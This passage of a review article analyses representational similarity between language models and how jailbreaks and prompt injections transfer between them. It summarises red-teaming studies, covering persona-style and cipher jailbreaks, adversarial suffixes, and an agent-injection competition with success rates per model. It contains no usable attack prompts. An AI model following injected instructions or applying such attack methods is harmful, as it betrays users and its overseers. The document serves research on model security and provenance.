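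*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw CKA tends to rise with the size of the models even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer, because more activations allow more chance correlations. For two tables of pure noise, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ activations, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 activations. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

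Depth causes a second problem, and this one affects both measures. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with permutation calibration. They shuffle the inputs for one model, so that model A's activations for one caption are paired with model B's for some unrelated picture. Then they repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, using the same shuffle for every layer. Doing this a few hundred times shows what scores the method produces when there is no relationship to find. They take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed and rescale the real score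 $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

If $\tau$ is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues had done. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

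Even that claim may be too strong for pictures and text. Among 1,024 inputs, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some may be only vaguely similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidates, so that close matches were available. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection. The two models seem to agree on broad categories, such as which pictures show cars, but disagree on which cars are most alike. The paper also found that newer language models did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on some of the original benchmarks.

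*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison can't show which of two differences between the measures matters, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this tree overlap also remained after calibration and generally rose with capability.

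The team then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its length. The weight was $e^{-|\log(D_A/D_B)|/\tau}$, where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two models, each relative to the typical spread of distances in that model. Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. At $\tau = 0.1$, where a 10% disagreement reduces the credit to 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original score on average and link overlap kept 34.9%. At $\tau = 0.01$, both kept less than 6%. So the models agree at both scales on which inputs belong together, but only roughly on how far apart they are.

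Koepke's criticism applies less to chatbots, because it concerns comparisons between pictures and text. When her team enlarged the collection for pairs of models that process the same kind of data, those pairs still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Six language models from several families also ranked the similarity of captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. It is therefore fairly clear that language models resemble one another, though explaining why is harder.

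### Architecture and web pages in common

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, compared 29 language models from five families on 1,024 captions. The average pair had a neighbour overlap of 0.562 at its best-matching layers, more than 50 times the chance level. Vision models agreed with one another somewhat less than language models did, and the researchers propose that all models converge on the structure of language. But much of the agreement among the language models could arise because they are all transformers trained on similar text.

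Untrained networks can show how much of the similarity between models comes from architecture. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and then did the same with randomly initialised versions. The untrained networks were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the architecture gives models a similar starting point and that training makes them less alike.

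The CKA scores alone don't establish this, because they are uncalibrated and 800 inputs are few for models with thousands of activations. With 800 inputs and 3,000 activations, pure noise would score about 0.79. If training concentrates a model's activations along fewer directions, it lowers that baseline, so part of the gap would come from the measure itself. However, neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 for untrained networks to 0.435 for trained ones, and its chance level here is below 0.01. Even a random transformer probably gives similar activations to prompts with similar wording and format, which could explain the high overlap between untrained networks.

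Permutation calibration can't remove this kind of similarity. Shuffling the inputs destroys every relationship between two models, including any that comes from their architecture, so two untrained networks could still be judged significantly similar. Jo and colleagues described the same problem for wrong answers, where the choice of null model determines how much similarity counts as excess. Untrained networks are the right baseline for testing whether learning made two models alike, but not for testing whether one developer copied another.

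Two further results from Usama and Chang are hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge on reality. Models resembled each other more on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the easier problems. The models were also much more alike in their earlier layers than in their later ones. The team divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be right, and found an average CKA of 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models may process a question in similar ways but compute their answers differently.

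Shared training data are harder to rule out than shared architecture as a cause of similarity between models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (September 2026) argues for convergence but concedes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping sources such as Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. It calls these models independently trained only in the sense that their architectures, training procedures and data selection differ. Its main reply is to compare vision models with language models, since pictures and text overlap little as training data. It still describes separating shared data from shared world structure as an open question.

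Even perfect similarity between models would not show what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't show which is the case, because both models may make the same mistake. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging on, and that measured similarity depends on the test inputs as well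 as the models.

### Changing one cause at a time

An experiment that separates shared text from shared world structure would keep the architecture, model size and amount of data fixed, and train several models from different random seeds in each of three conditions. (A seed determines a model's random starting weights and usually the order of its data.)

| What the two models are trained on | Similarity if shared text is the cause | Similarity if world structure is the cause |
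|---|---|---|
| The same text | High | High |
| Different texts about the same world, with no documents or translations in common | Low | High |
| Different texts about worlds with different structures | Low | Low |

Untrained copies of the same networks would show how much similarity comes from architecture alone. The second condition is decisive but difficult to arrange with real text, because news stories and encyclopaedia articles circulate in many languages. Comparing vision models with language models comes close to meeting it. The agreement in that comparison was coarse, but finer agreement may have been impossible because captions leave out much of what pictures contain.

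Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) carried out parts of this design with small models in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of image classifiers and pairs of text generators, and varied the share of identical training examples from none to all. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every setting. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, so differences in size can't explain the increase. But even pairs with no examples in common had training data from the same collection, such as Shakespeare's works or a set of simple stories. The experiment therefore shows that sharing particular examples matters, but not what happens when two models learn from different kinds of text.

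In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits and changed only the labels. In one pair, one model might learn shapes and the other digits, while in another pair both models learned shape, digit and colour. The more the two models' tasks overlapped, the higher the CKA between them. This supports the idea that tasks constrain representations, but it also suggests that two developers who train for the same goals could produce similar models without sharing their own data.

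*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. During training, their predictions became more alike for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". For other tokens, the predictions could end up less alike than before training, when every model gave almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. Larger models converged faster, as the hypothesis predicts.

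Seed variation also provides a baseline for measuring the effect of data. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared closely matched models with 310 million parameters, some trained only on English and others on English and a second language. Adding the second language changed how the models arranged English concepts relative to one another more than changing the seed of an English-only model did. The difference was largest in the middle layers. Each bilingual condition had only one seed, and the experiment did not test whether the models' outputs changed. Still, the result suggests that a model's representation depends partly on the mixture of text it was trained on, and not only on the world that the text describes.

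The clearest evidence that models can converge without sharing text comes from artificial languages. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences from a tree of rules. An abstract symbol at the top expands into more specific symbols at each level until the bottom level gives the words. Two languages shared the upper-level rules but had different rules and symbols at the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation had the same abstract structure but entirely different words. The team trained one small transformer on each language, starting from separate random weights.

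The two transformers nevertheless arranged translated sentences in similar neighbourhoods. The similarity was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. It was stronger when the languages shared more rules, and in models trained on both languages it grew with the amount of training data.

The theory explains this pattern by working out the best possible way to predict the next word. The predictor first moves up the tree, inferring the hidden symbols from the words so far, and then moves back down to predict the next word. The languages share only the upper levels of the tree, so similarity can appear only when the computation reaches those levels, in the middle of the network. The similarity is never complete because the predictor must also keep track of language-specific details for the way back down. Doshi and colleagues built networks that carry out this procedure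 exactly, and the similarity between these networks rose and fell across the layers roughly as it did in the trained transformers.

This experiment comes close to the decisive condition in the table, and the two transformers were similar, as the convergence explanation predicts. But the researchers built the common structure into both languages, and the transformers had the same architecture. The experiment shows that shared structure can produce similarity without shared text, but not how much of the similarity between commercial models arises this way.

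Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar neighbourhoods from shared coordinates. Two city maps can show the same places next to one another, but if one is upside down, directions written for the first won't work on the second. Similarly, a probe trained on one language may fail on the other even when the neighbourhoods match. Within a single model trained on both languages, probes transferred well only if the training data included enough sentences mixing the two. The fewer mixed sentences there were, the more data the model needed, roughly in inverse proportion. Without any, extra data did not produce substantial transfer. Separate models have no common coordinates, so moving a probe between them generally requires a learned transformation from one model's activations to the other's.

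Angell's team found that similar representations help predict which jailbreaks transfer, but they don't guarantee similar weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which jailbreaks worked against different models. The results matched much more closely between models that shared a base model and differed only in their post-training seeds than between models that shared only a training recipe. The researchers then pretrained the base model again from its original seed on their own hardware and software, which kept the starting weights and data order the same and left only small computational differences. Even so, the match between models built on the new runs and models built on the original was only slightly closer than between models that shared only a recipe. Keeping only the starting weights or only the data order the same did not detectably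 improve the match.

Some of a model's weaknesses therefore seem to depend on the particular training run that produced its weights. The same recipe, data and world would not by themselves reproduce these weaknesses, but copying the weights would. If unusually similar sets of jailbreaks work on two models, that could be evidence that they share a base model, as long as the comparison group includes pairs with the same recipe.

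## Twenty open models tested on the same jailbreak prompts

If jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text, models that represent text alike should be vulnerable to the same ones. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested this on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* and concluded that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations. If this is right, two models can share jailbreaks without copying or common safety training. Earlier sections drew on the first version of this paper, posted in 2025 under another title.

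### About two million responses

Seven of the models came from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven from Google's Gemma family and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,329 prompts from a public benchmark, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Persona-style strategies put the request into a role-play or give a plausible reason for it, while cipher-based strategies encode or garble it.

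The models gave ten responses to each prompt, about two million in total, and GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much useful help it gave with the harmful request. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but leave its answers too confused to help, so judges that count every non-refusal as a success overestimate transfer. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten responses included both a 0 and a 1. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that even ten responses are far too few to catch rare failures. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, the probability that none of ten responses complies is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

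The team examined two predictors of whether a prompt would work on a target model. The first was the prompt's strength, meaning its average score on the source model. The second was how similar the two models' representations were, measured on 10,000 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The team calculated neighbour overlap as intersection over union, with 100 neighbours per prompt, using activations from the end of the prompt, four-fifths of the way through each network. A similarity of 0.28 means the two models share on average about 44 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, and 0.42 means they share about 59.

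### What the transfer score measures

For each pair of models, the team calculated a transfer AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). A prompt counts as a success on the target if at least one of its ten responses scores 0.5 or more. If $x^+$ is a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target, $x^-$ is one that fails, and $\mu_S$ is strength on the source, then

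$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\mu_S(x^+) > \mu_S(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\mu_S(x^+) = \mu_S(x^-)\big).$$

Suppose three prompts succeed on the target and have strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on the source, while two prompts fail and have strengths of 0.5 and 0. There are six ways to pair a successful prompt with a failed one. In five of them the successful prompt is stronger on the source, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source gives no information about the target.

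Unlike the transfer rate, the AUROC doesn't rise just because the target is easy to jailbreak. It is also a poor measure of how often jailbreaks transfer. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts work on a target, the AUROC could be above 0.9, yet at least 90% of the 1,000 prompts that were strongest on the source would still fail on the target. The team averaged the AUROCs for the two directions to get one score for each of the 190 pairs of models.

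Similarity and transfer were only loosely correlated. No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Weak transfer across a large set of prompts is therefore a sign that two models represent text differently. Strong transfer doesn't show that they represent it alike, so these data don't support inferring that two models are related because the same jailbreaks work on both.

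Differences in the strength of the attacks can explain why dissimilar pairs sometimes scored high. Take the earlier hypothetical case in which half the attacks work 90% of the time, half work 10% of the time, and the models are unrelated. If strength on the source reveals which half an attack belongs to and nothing else, the AUROC is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.90.$$

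The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the team took as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Those six form 15 pairs, too few to separate the effect of size from that of model family.

### Students trained on harmless answers

Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity might only be a proxy for the real cause of transfer, so the team tried to raise similarity and see whether transfer rose too. They chose three pairs of models from different families, each with a student smaller than its teacher, and trained the student only on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions.

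Fine-tuning of this kind tends to destroy a model's safeguards. To prevent that, the team added 5,120 of the student's own refusals, ten for each of 512 harmful requests. Angell said that without them, the student stopped refusing altogether.

| Teacher | Student | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |
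| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.10 to 0.12 |

These are large changes, since similarity between any two of the original models rarely exceeded 0.5. Most of the rise came early in training. But distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion-parameter one left their similarity almost unchanged. Angell and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's capacity limits how similar the two can become, and that such models already share training data or descend from one another. It would help to know whether transfer also stayed flat, because if it rose, something other than similarity must have raised it.

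For the three cross-family pairs, the team selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose after distillation in all three pairs, at every threshold for "strong" tested from 0.5 to 0.9. The gain was small for the smaller models and larger for the 14-billion-parameter student. Attacks developed specifically on the students also transferred better after distillation, with a relative gain that was marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% for a larger one and higher for the largest.

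The teacher did not change during the experiment, so each prompt worked as well on it afterwards as before. For the fixed prompts, transfer could rise only because training changed which of them were strong on the student. The student might have become vulnerable to prompts that already worked on the teacher, or resistant to prompts that didn't. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher. If training makes the student resist 30 of the other 60, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 57%, although the student has no new vulnerability.

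At least one strategy in the study changed in this way. A well-known role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but worked poorly on Llama 3.1. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen student became much more resistant to it. Angell presented this as a single qualitative example. Still, it means that students inheriting their teachers' vulnerabilities can't explain all of the rise in transfer, although the team described the result that way in 2025.

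### Are shared representations the cause?

Two versions of the final abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* differ on how strong the evidence is. One states that distillation "causally increases transfer", and the other that it does so "systematically". Both conclude that transfer is a consequence of aligned representations. The experiment shows that distillation can change which jailbreaks transfer, but it is less clear that it does so through representations.

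Training on a teacher's answers also changes the student's style, its habits and possibly how readily it goes along with a request, any of which could affect how it responds to a jailbreak. The students saw only harmless answers, so they cannot have copied the teacher's responses to jailbreaks, but they could still have picked up a general tendency, such as being more or less accommodating. To isolate the effect of representations, researchers would have to bring two models' activations closer together while leaving their ordinary answers unchanged.

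It is also possible that any fine-tuning would have had some of the same effect. If extra training makes a student more robust in general, perhaps only the strongest jailbreaks will still work on it, and those are the most likely to work on any other model. An audience member at the talk asked whether the student's new resistance came from the teacher or was a side effect of fine-tuning, and Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Transfer did rise in every pair and at every threshold, which favours the team's explanation. A better test would be to train the same student on a third model's answers and see whether transfer to the original teacher rises just as much.

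The rise in similarity needs the same control. The 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity and the 52,000 used for distillation both came from Alpaca, so the students had apparently trained on the prompts later used to compare them with their teachers. Similarity may have risen less on prompts the students hadn't seen. The jailbreak results don't have this problem, because those prompts came from a different dataset.

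Angell and colleagues measured similarity at a single layer, chosen because it predicted transfer best. This choice makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. During distillation, similarity levelled off early and did not follow the same curve as transfer. They explain that transfer depends on the whole network, while their measure covers only one layer. That is plausible, but it means the measure misses part of what drives transfer.

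Evidence from related models suggests that the later layers are at least a sensible place to look. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the activations of a Llama 2 chat model to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to fine-tuned versions of it. On a fine-tuned version not used to train the probes, accuracy rose with depth and stayed at around 75% or higher from about the fifteenth layer onwards. Representations therefore carry information about transfer within one lineage, but the result doesn't show that similar representations would have the same effect in unrelated models.

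Another member of the audience objected that a model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist but argued that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass. If similarity on harmless prompts still predicts which jailbreaks work, the connection can't be limited to the mechanisms that produce refusals.

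He also thinks several mechanisms are probably involved. Adversarial suffixes seem to suppress an activation direction associated with refusal, while persona-style prompts set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Persona-style prompts transferred far more often than cipher-based ones in the study. The team's explanation is that natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of individual models. But persona-style prompts were also the most successful overall, and a model that can't decode a cipher can't give a useful answer to it. The difference in transfer could therefore come entirely from the strength of the prompts and the models' ability to decode ciphers.

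In 57 of the 190 pairs, both models come from the same family, and these pairs tended to be the most similar. Angell attributed this to shared training data and to distillation within families. Either could also give two models the same vulnerabilities, in which case similarity would predict transfer without causing it. The team addressed this with the distillation experiment, which used only cross-family pairs. It would also help to check whether similarity still predicts transfer among the other 133 pairs, though differences in ability could matter even there, since capable models tend to resemble one another and are better at decoding ciphers.

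*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* helps separate the effects of shared data and shared weights by comparing 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate runs of the same safety training on each resulting base model. The rates at which prompts got past refusals had an average correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same base model, 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. Sharing a dataset therefore added very little by itself. All the models had the same architecture and almost all had the same safety training, which may be why even the least related pairs matched so closely.

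**Attack strength.** The last objection concerns the null model. Strength on the source is partly a property of the prompt, because some prompts work on nearly everything. The strongest reply available to Angell's team is that this would raise the transfer AUROC for similar and dissimilar pairs alike, so it can't explain why only dissimilar pairs had low scores. But the results would be more informative if the team first removed the effect of strength, much as Jo and colleagues removed question difficulty. The study of identically trained models did this by splitting a model's score on strategy $j$ and request $r$ into parts:

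$$s_{jr} = m + a_j + b_r + e_{jr}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's average, $a_j$ is how well the strategy works in general, $b_r$ is how easily the model complies with the request, and $e_{jr}$ is what remains for that combination of strategy and request. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, the correlation between models with the same base was originally 0.210 higher than between models that shared only their data. Comparing only the remainders increased the gap to 0.525. The general effects of strategies and requests had hidden much of the similarity between models with the same base.

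Angell's prompts suit this method well because every strategy was applied to every request. Estimating $a_j$ separately for each model, as the other study did, would also remove the effect of a strategy that works unusually well on only a few models. The role-play jailbreak described above worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, and this pattern could be a clue to those models' history. Estimating $a_j$ as an average over all models would preserve the pattern.

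### Implications for undisclosed distillation

The intervention shows that a developer can make its model's jailbreak behaviour more like a rival's without collecting any harmful answers. Training on ordinary answers was enough, even between families with different tokenizers and when a finished chat model was trained for only one pass through the data. A developer that distilled a rival's model could therefore truthfully say that it never asked about anything dangerous, and the two models might still share jailbreaks.

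Shared jailbreaks alone don't establish that one model was distilled from another. The team compared each student with the same model before distillation, but an outsider investigating a commercial model rarely has an earlier copy. Nor can an outsider measure representational similarity to a closed model, since that requires access to its activations. The outsider can measure only the level of transfer, and some dissimilar pairs in the study had high transfer without any distillation by the team. An investigator would need to know how often comparable models with no such link have high transfer. The study also can't establish how large the effect would be in a commercial model that learned from many other sources, because it tested three student-teacher pairs, all trained with the same settings.

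A full profile of which prompts work and which don't is more promising than any single jailbreak, and it can be very distinctive when weights have been copied. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, one model's profile always picked out another built on the same pretraining run from among 75 candidates. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. But the researchers tested this with only one post-training recipe and did not test distillation. Distillation would probably leave a weaker match, because Angell's students moved only part of the way towards their teachers. Two models might also match because both had learned from a third.

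## Prompts that work on many models: attack strength and model family

Some attacks work on nearly every model, and some models resist nearly every attack, so the transfer rate between two unrelated models can be high or low. This effect is easy to see in tests of AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser on someone's behalf. Attackers can target an agent with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent will read, such as a message or a file.

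*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

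The organisers then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679, and ran each one once on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four of the models can't process images, so they got only 2,449 of the attacks. Of the attacks each model received, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The Opus figure includes reruns of the 44 attacks that had already worked on it. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on.

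| Model the attacks had broken | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but two features of the competition also favoured this result. Participants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models, so some of the attacks that broke Opus may have broken weaker models first. Many attacks were also near-copies. One participant contributed 63 almost identical attacks, which together covered 9 models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

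The percentages are also less precise than they look. With only 44 attacks from Opus, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, even if the attacks were independent. An attack that worked once also doesn't always work again. When the organisers reran successful competition attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked at least half the time. The right baseline for the 44–81% is therefore this repeat rate, which may be well below 100%.

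### What strength alone predicts

Suppose that ten attacks have strengths from 1 to 10, and that three unrelated models differ in how strong an attack they can resist. The weakest model falls to the nine attacks of strength 2 or more, the middle one to the six of strength 5 or more, and the strongest to the three of strength 8 or more. All three attacks that break the strongest model also break the other two, a transfer rate of 100%. Of the nine that break the weakest model, only three break the strongest, a rate of 33%. This is the same kind of asymmetry as in the competition, but here the models share no data, recipe or lineage, and the attacks differ only in strength, not in the kind of weakness they exploit.

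A benchmark for web agents provides a cleaner test because every model got the same attacks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) placed 630 combinations of task and injection in copies of six popular websites. An injection counted as successful if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. The table gives the percentage of injections successful on each source model that also succeeded on each target model. The number after each source model is how many of the 630 succeeded on it. Some of these counts are calculated from the published percentages.

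| Source | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80) | – | 74 | 90 | 81 | 79 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (104) | 57 | – | 78 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56 | 63 | – | 70 | 72 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (171) | 38 | 42 | 52 | – | 67 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (192) | 33 | 39 | 48 | 60 | – | 76 |
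| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26 | 29 | 39 | 48 | 53 | – |

Injections that broke GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that broke DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that most attacks that succeed against the most robust model also succeed against weaker ones, as in the ten-attack example.

In this benchmark the asymmetry follows from arithmetic. GPT-5 and Claude both fell to the same 72 injections. Those 72 are 90% of the 80 that broke GPT-5 but only 56% of the 128 that broke Claude. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ injections break models A and B, and $n_{AB}$ break both, then

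$$\frac{\text{transfer from A to B}}{\text{transfer from B to A}} = \frac{n_{AB}/n_A}{n_{AB}/n_B} = \frac{n_B}{n_A}.$$

The ratio between the two directions therefore depends only on how often each model falls to injections overall. It would be the same for two copies of one model with different safety filters as for two models with nothing in common. (The competition matrix doesn't follow this rule exactly, because the organisers chose a different set of attacks for each source.)

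A model also doesn't have to be well defended to be a good source of transferable attacks. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its tasks when no one was attacking it, so it probably resisted some injections because it was bad at using websites. Yet the injections that broke it transferred at an average of 70%, slightly better than those that broke Claude, which completed 83% of its tasks.

### What remains after removing strength

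The size of the overlap is more informative than the asymmetry. If success on GPT-5 and success on Claude were independent, about $80 \times 128/630 \approx 16$ injections would work on both, far fewer than the actual 72. But injections differ in strength, and one reason is obvious from the benchmark's own results: buttons worked much better than links. They accounted for 77 of the 80 injections that broke GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 that broke Claude. If half of the 630 injections used buttons, the expected overlap between unrelated models becomes

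$$\frac{77 \times 113}{315} + \frac{3 \times 15}{315} \approx 28.$$

Allowing for this one feature closes about a fifth of the gap. Position on the page also mattered in a separate test on the copy of LinkedIn, where average success ranged from 4% to 52% across four positions when the user's request did not specify where to look. Differences in wording and task would probably explain more of the overlap, but nobody can list every such feature in advance.

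The alternative is to estimate each attack's strength and each model's robustness from the results, as Jo and colleagues did for question difficulty and ability. The next step is to check whether the same attacks work on two models more often than those estimates predict.

In practice this means looking for attacks that break stronger models but fail on weaker ones. Suppose that five more attacks break the strongest and middle models in the example but fail on the weakest. Any attack strong enough to break the first two models should also break the third, so strength can't explain these five, but a quirk shared by the first two could. The five attacks would also lower the transfer rate from the strongest model to the weakest from 100% to 3 in 8, so a low transfer rate to a third model can be part of the evidence that two models are related.

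The web-agent results allow a rough version of this check, because GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI. GPT-OSS was somewhat harder to break than Gemini, so injections that had broken Claude, Llama or DeepSeek-R1 worked less often on GPT-OSS than on Gemini, by 2 to 6 percentage points. But of the 80 injections that had broken GPT-5, 65 worked on GPT-OSS and 63 on Gemini. If they had followed the same pattern as the others, about 60 would have worked on GPT-OSS. A family relationship would predict an excess like this, but the excess is only about five injections, each run once, and could easily be chance.

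Without that correction, the closest pair would have been GPT-5 and Claude. Across all 630 injections, success on GPT-5 correlates at about 0.66 with success on Claude and at only 0.46 with success on GPT-OSS. One reason is that success on two models can't correlate very highly when twice as many attacks work on one as on the other, so raw correlations tend to be higher for pairs with similar robustness.

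Either model family or attack strength could also explain part of the competition matrix. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time. Sonnet is in the same family as Opus, but it was also the second most robust Claude model, so strength predicts this result too. Attacks from the third most robust, Haiku 4.5, did not reach 10% on Opus, although Haiku is also in the family. Separating the two explanations would require fitting strength and robustness to the individual attacks, preferably after merging the near-copies.

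Harmless prompts tuned to bring out an ability need a similar correction, but the target usually has some success without them. If a tuned prompt raises the source model's score on a mathematics test from 60% to 75%, but the target's only from 92% to 94%, the prompt may have transferred badly or the target may have had little left to gain. The useful comparison is between the target's gain from this prompt and its gain from prompts tuned on other models. The AI Security Institute believes that elicitation methods transfer poorly across models and tasks, which suggests that such gains are often lost. However, a lost gain doesn't by itself mean that two models were trained differently.

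### Suffixes within and across families

Adversarial suffixes seem to depend more on the model they came from than human-written attacks do. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested machine-optimised strings developed on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 combinations of user task and attack goal for which at least some of the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B.

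| Target | Strings tuned to one task | Strings tuned to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that these strings are largely specific to a model family. The difference is large, and size alone can't explain it, since the strings still worked fairly often on a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source. But GPT-5 is hard to break even with attacks developed directly against it. Those from another automated method succeeded less than 5% of the time, so a transferred string had little chance of doing well however closely the models were related.

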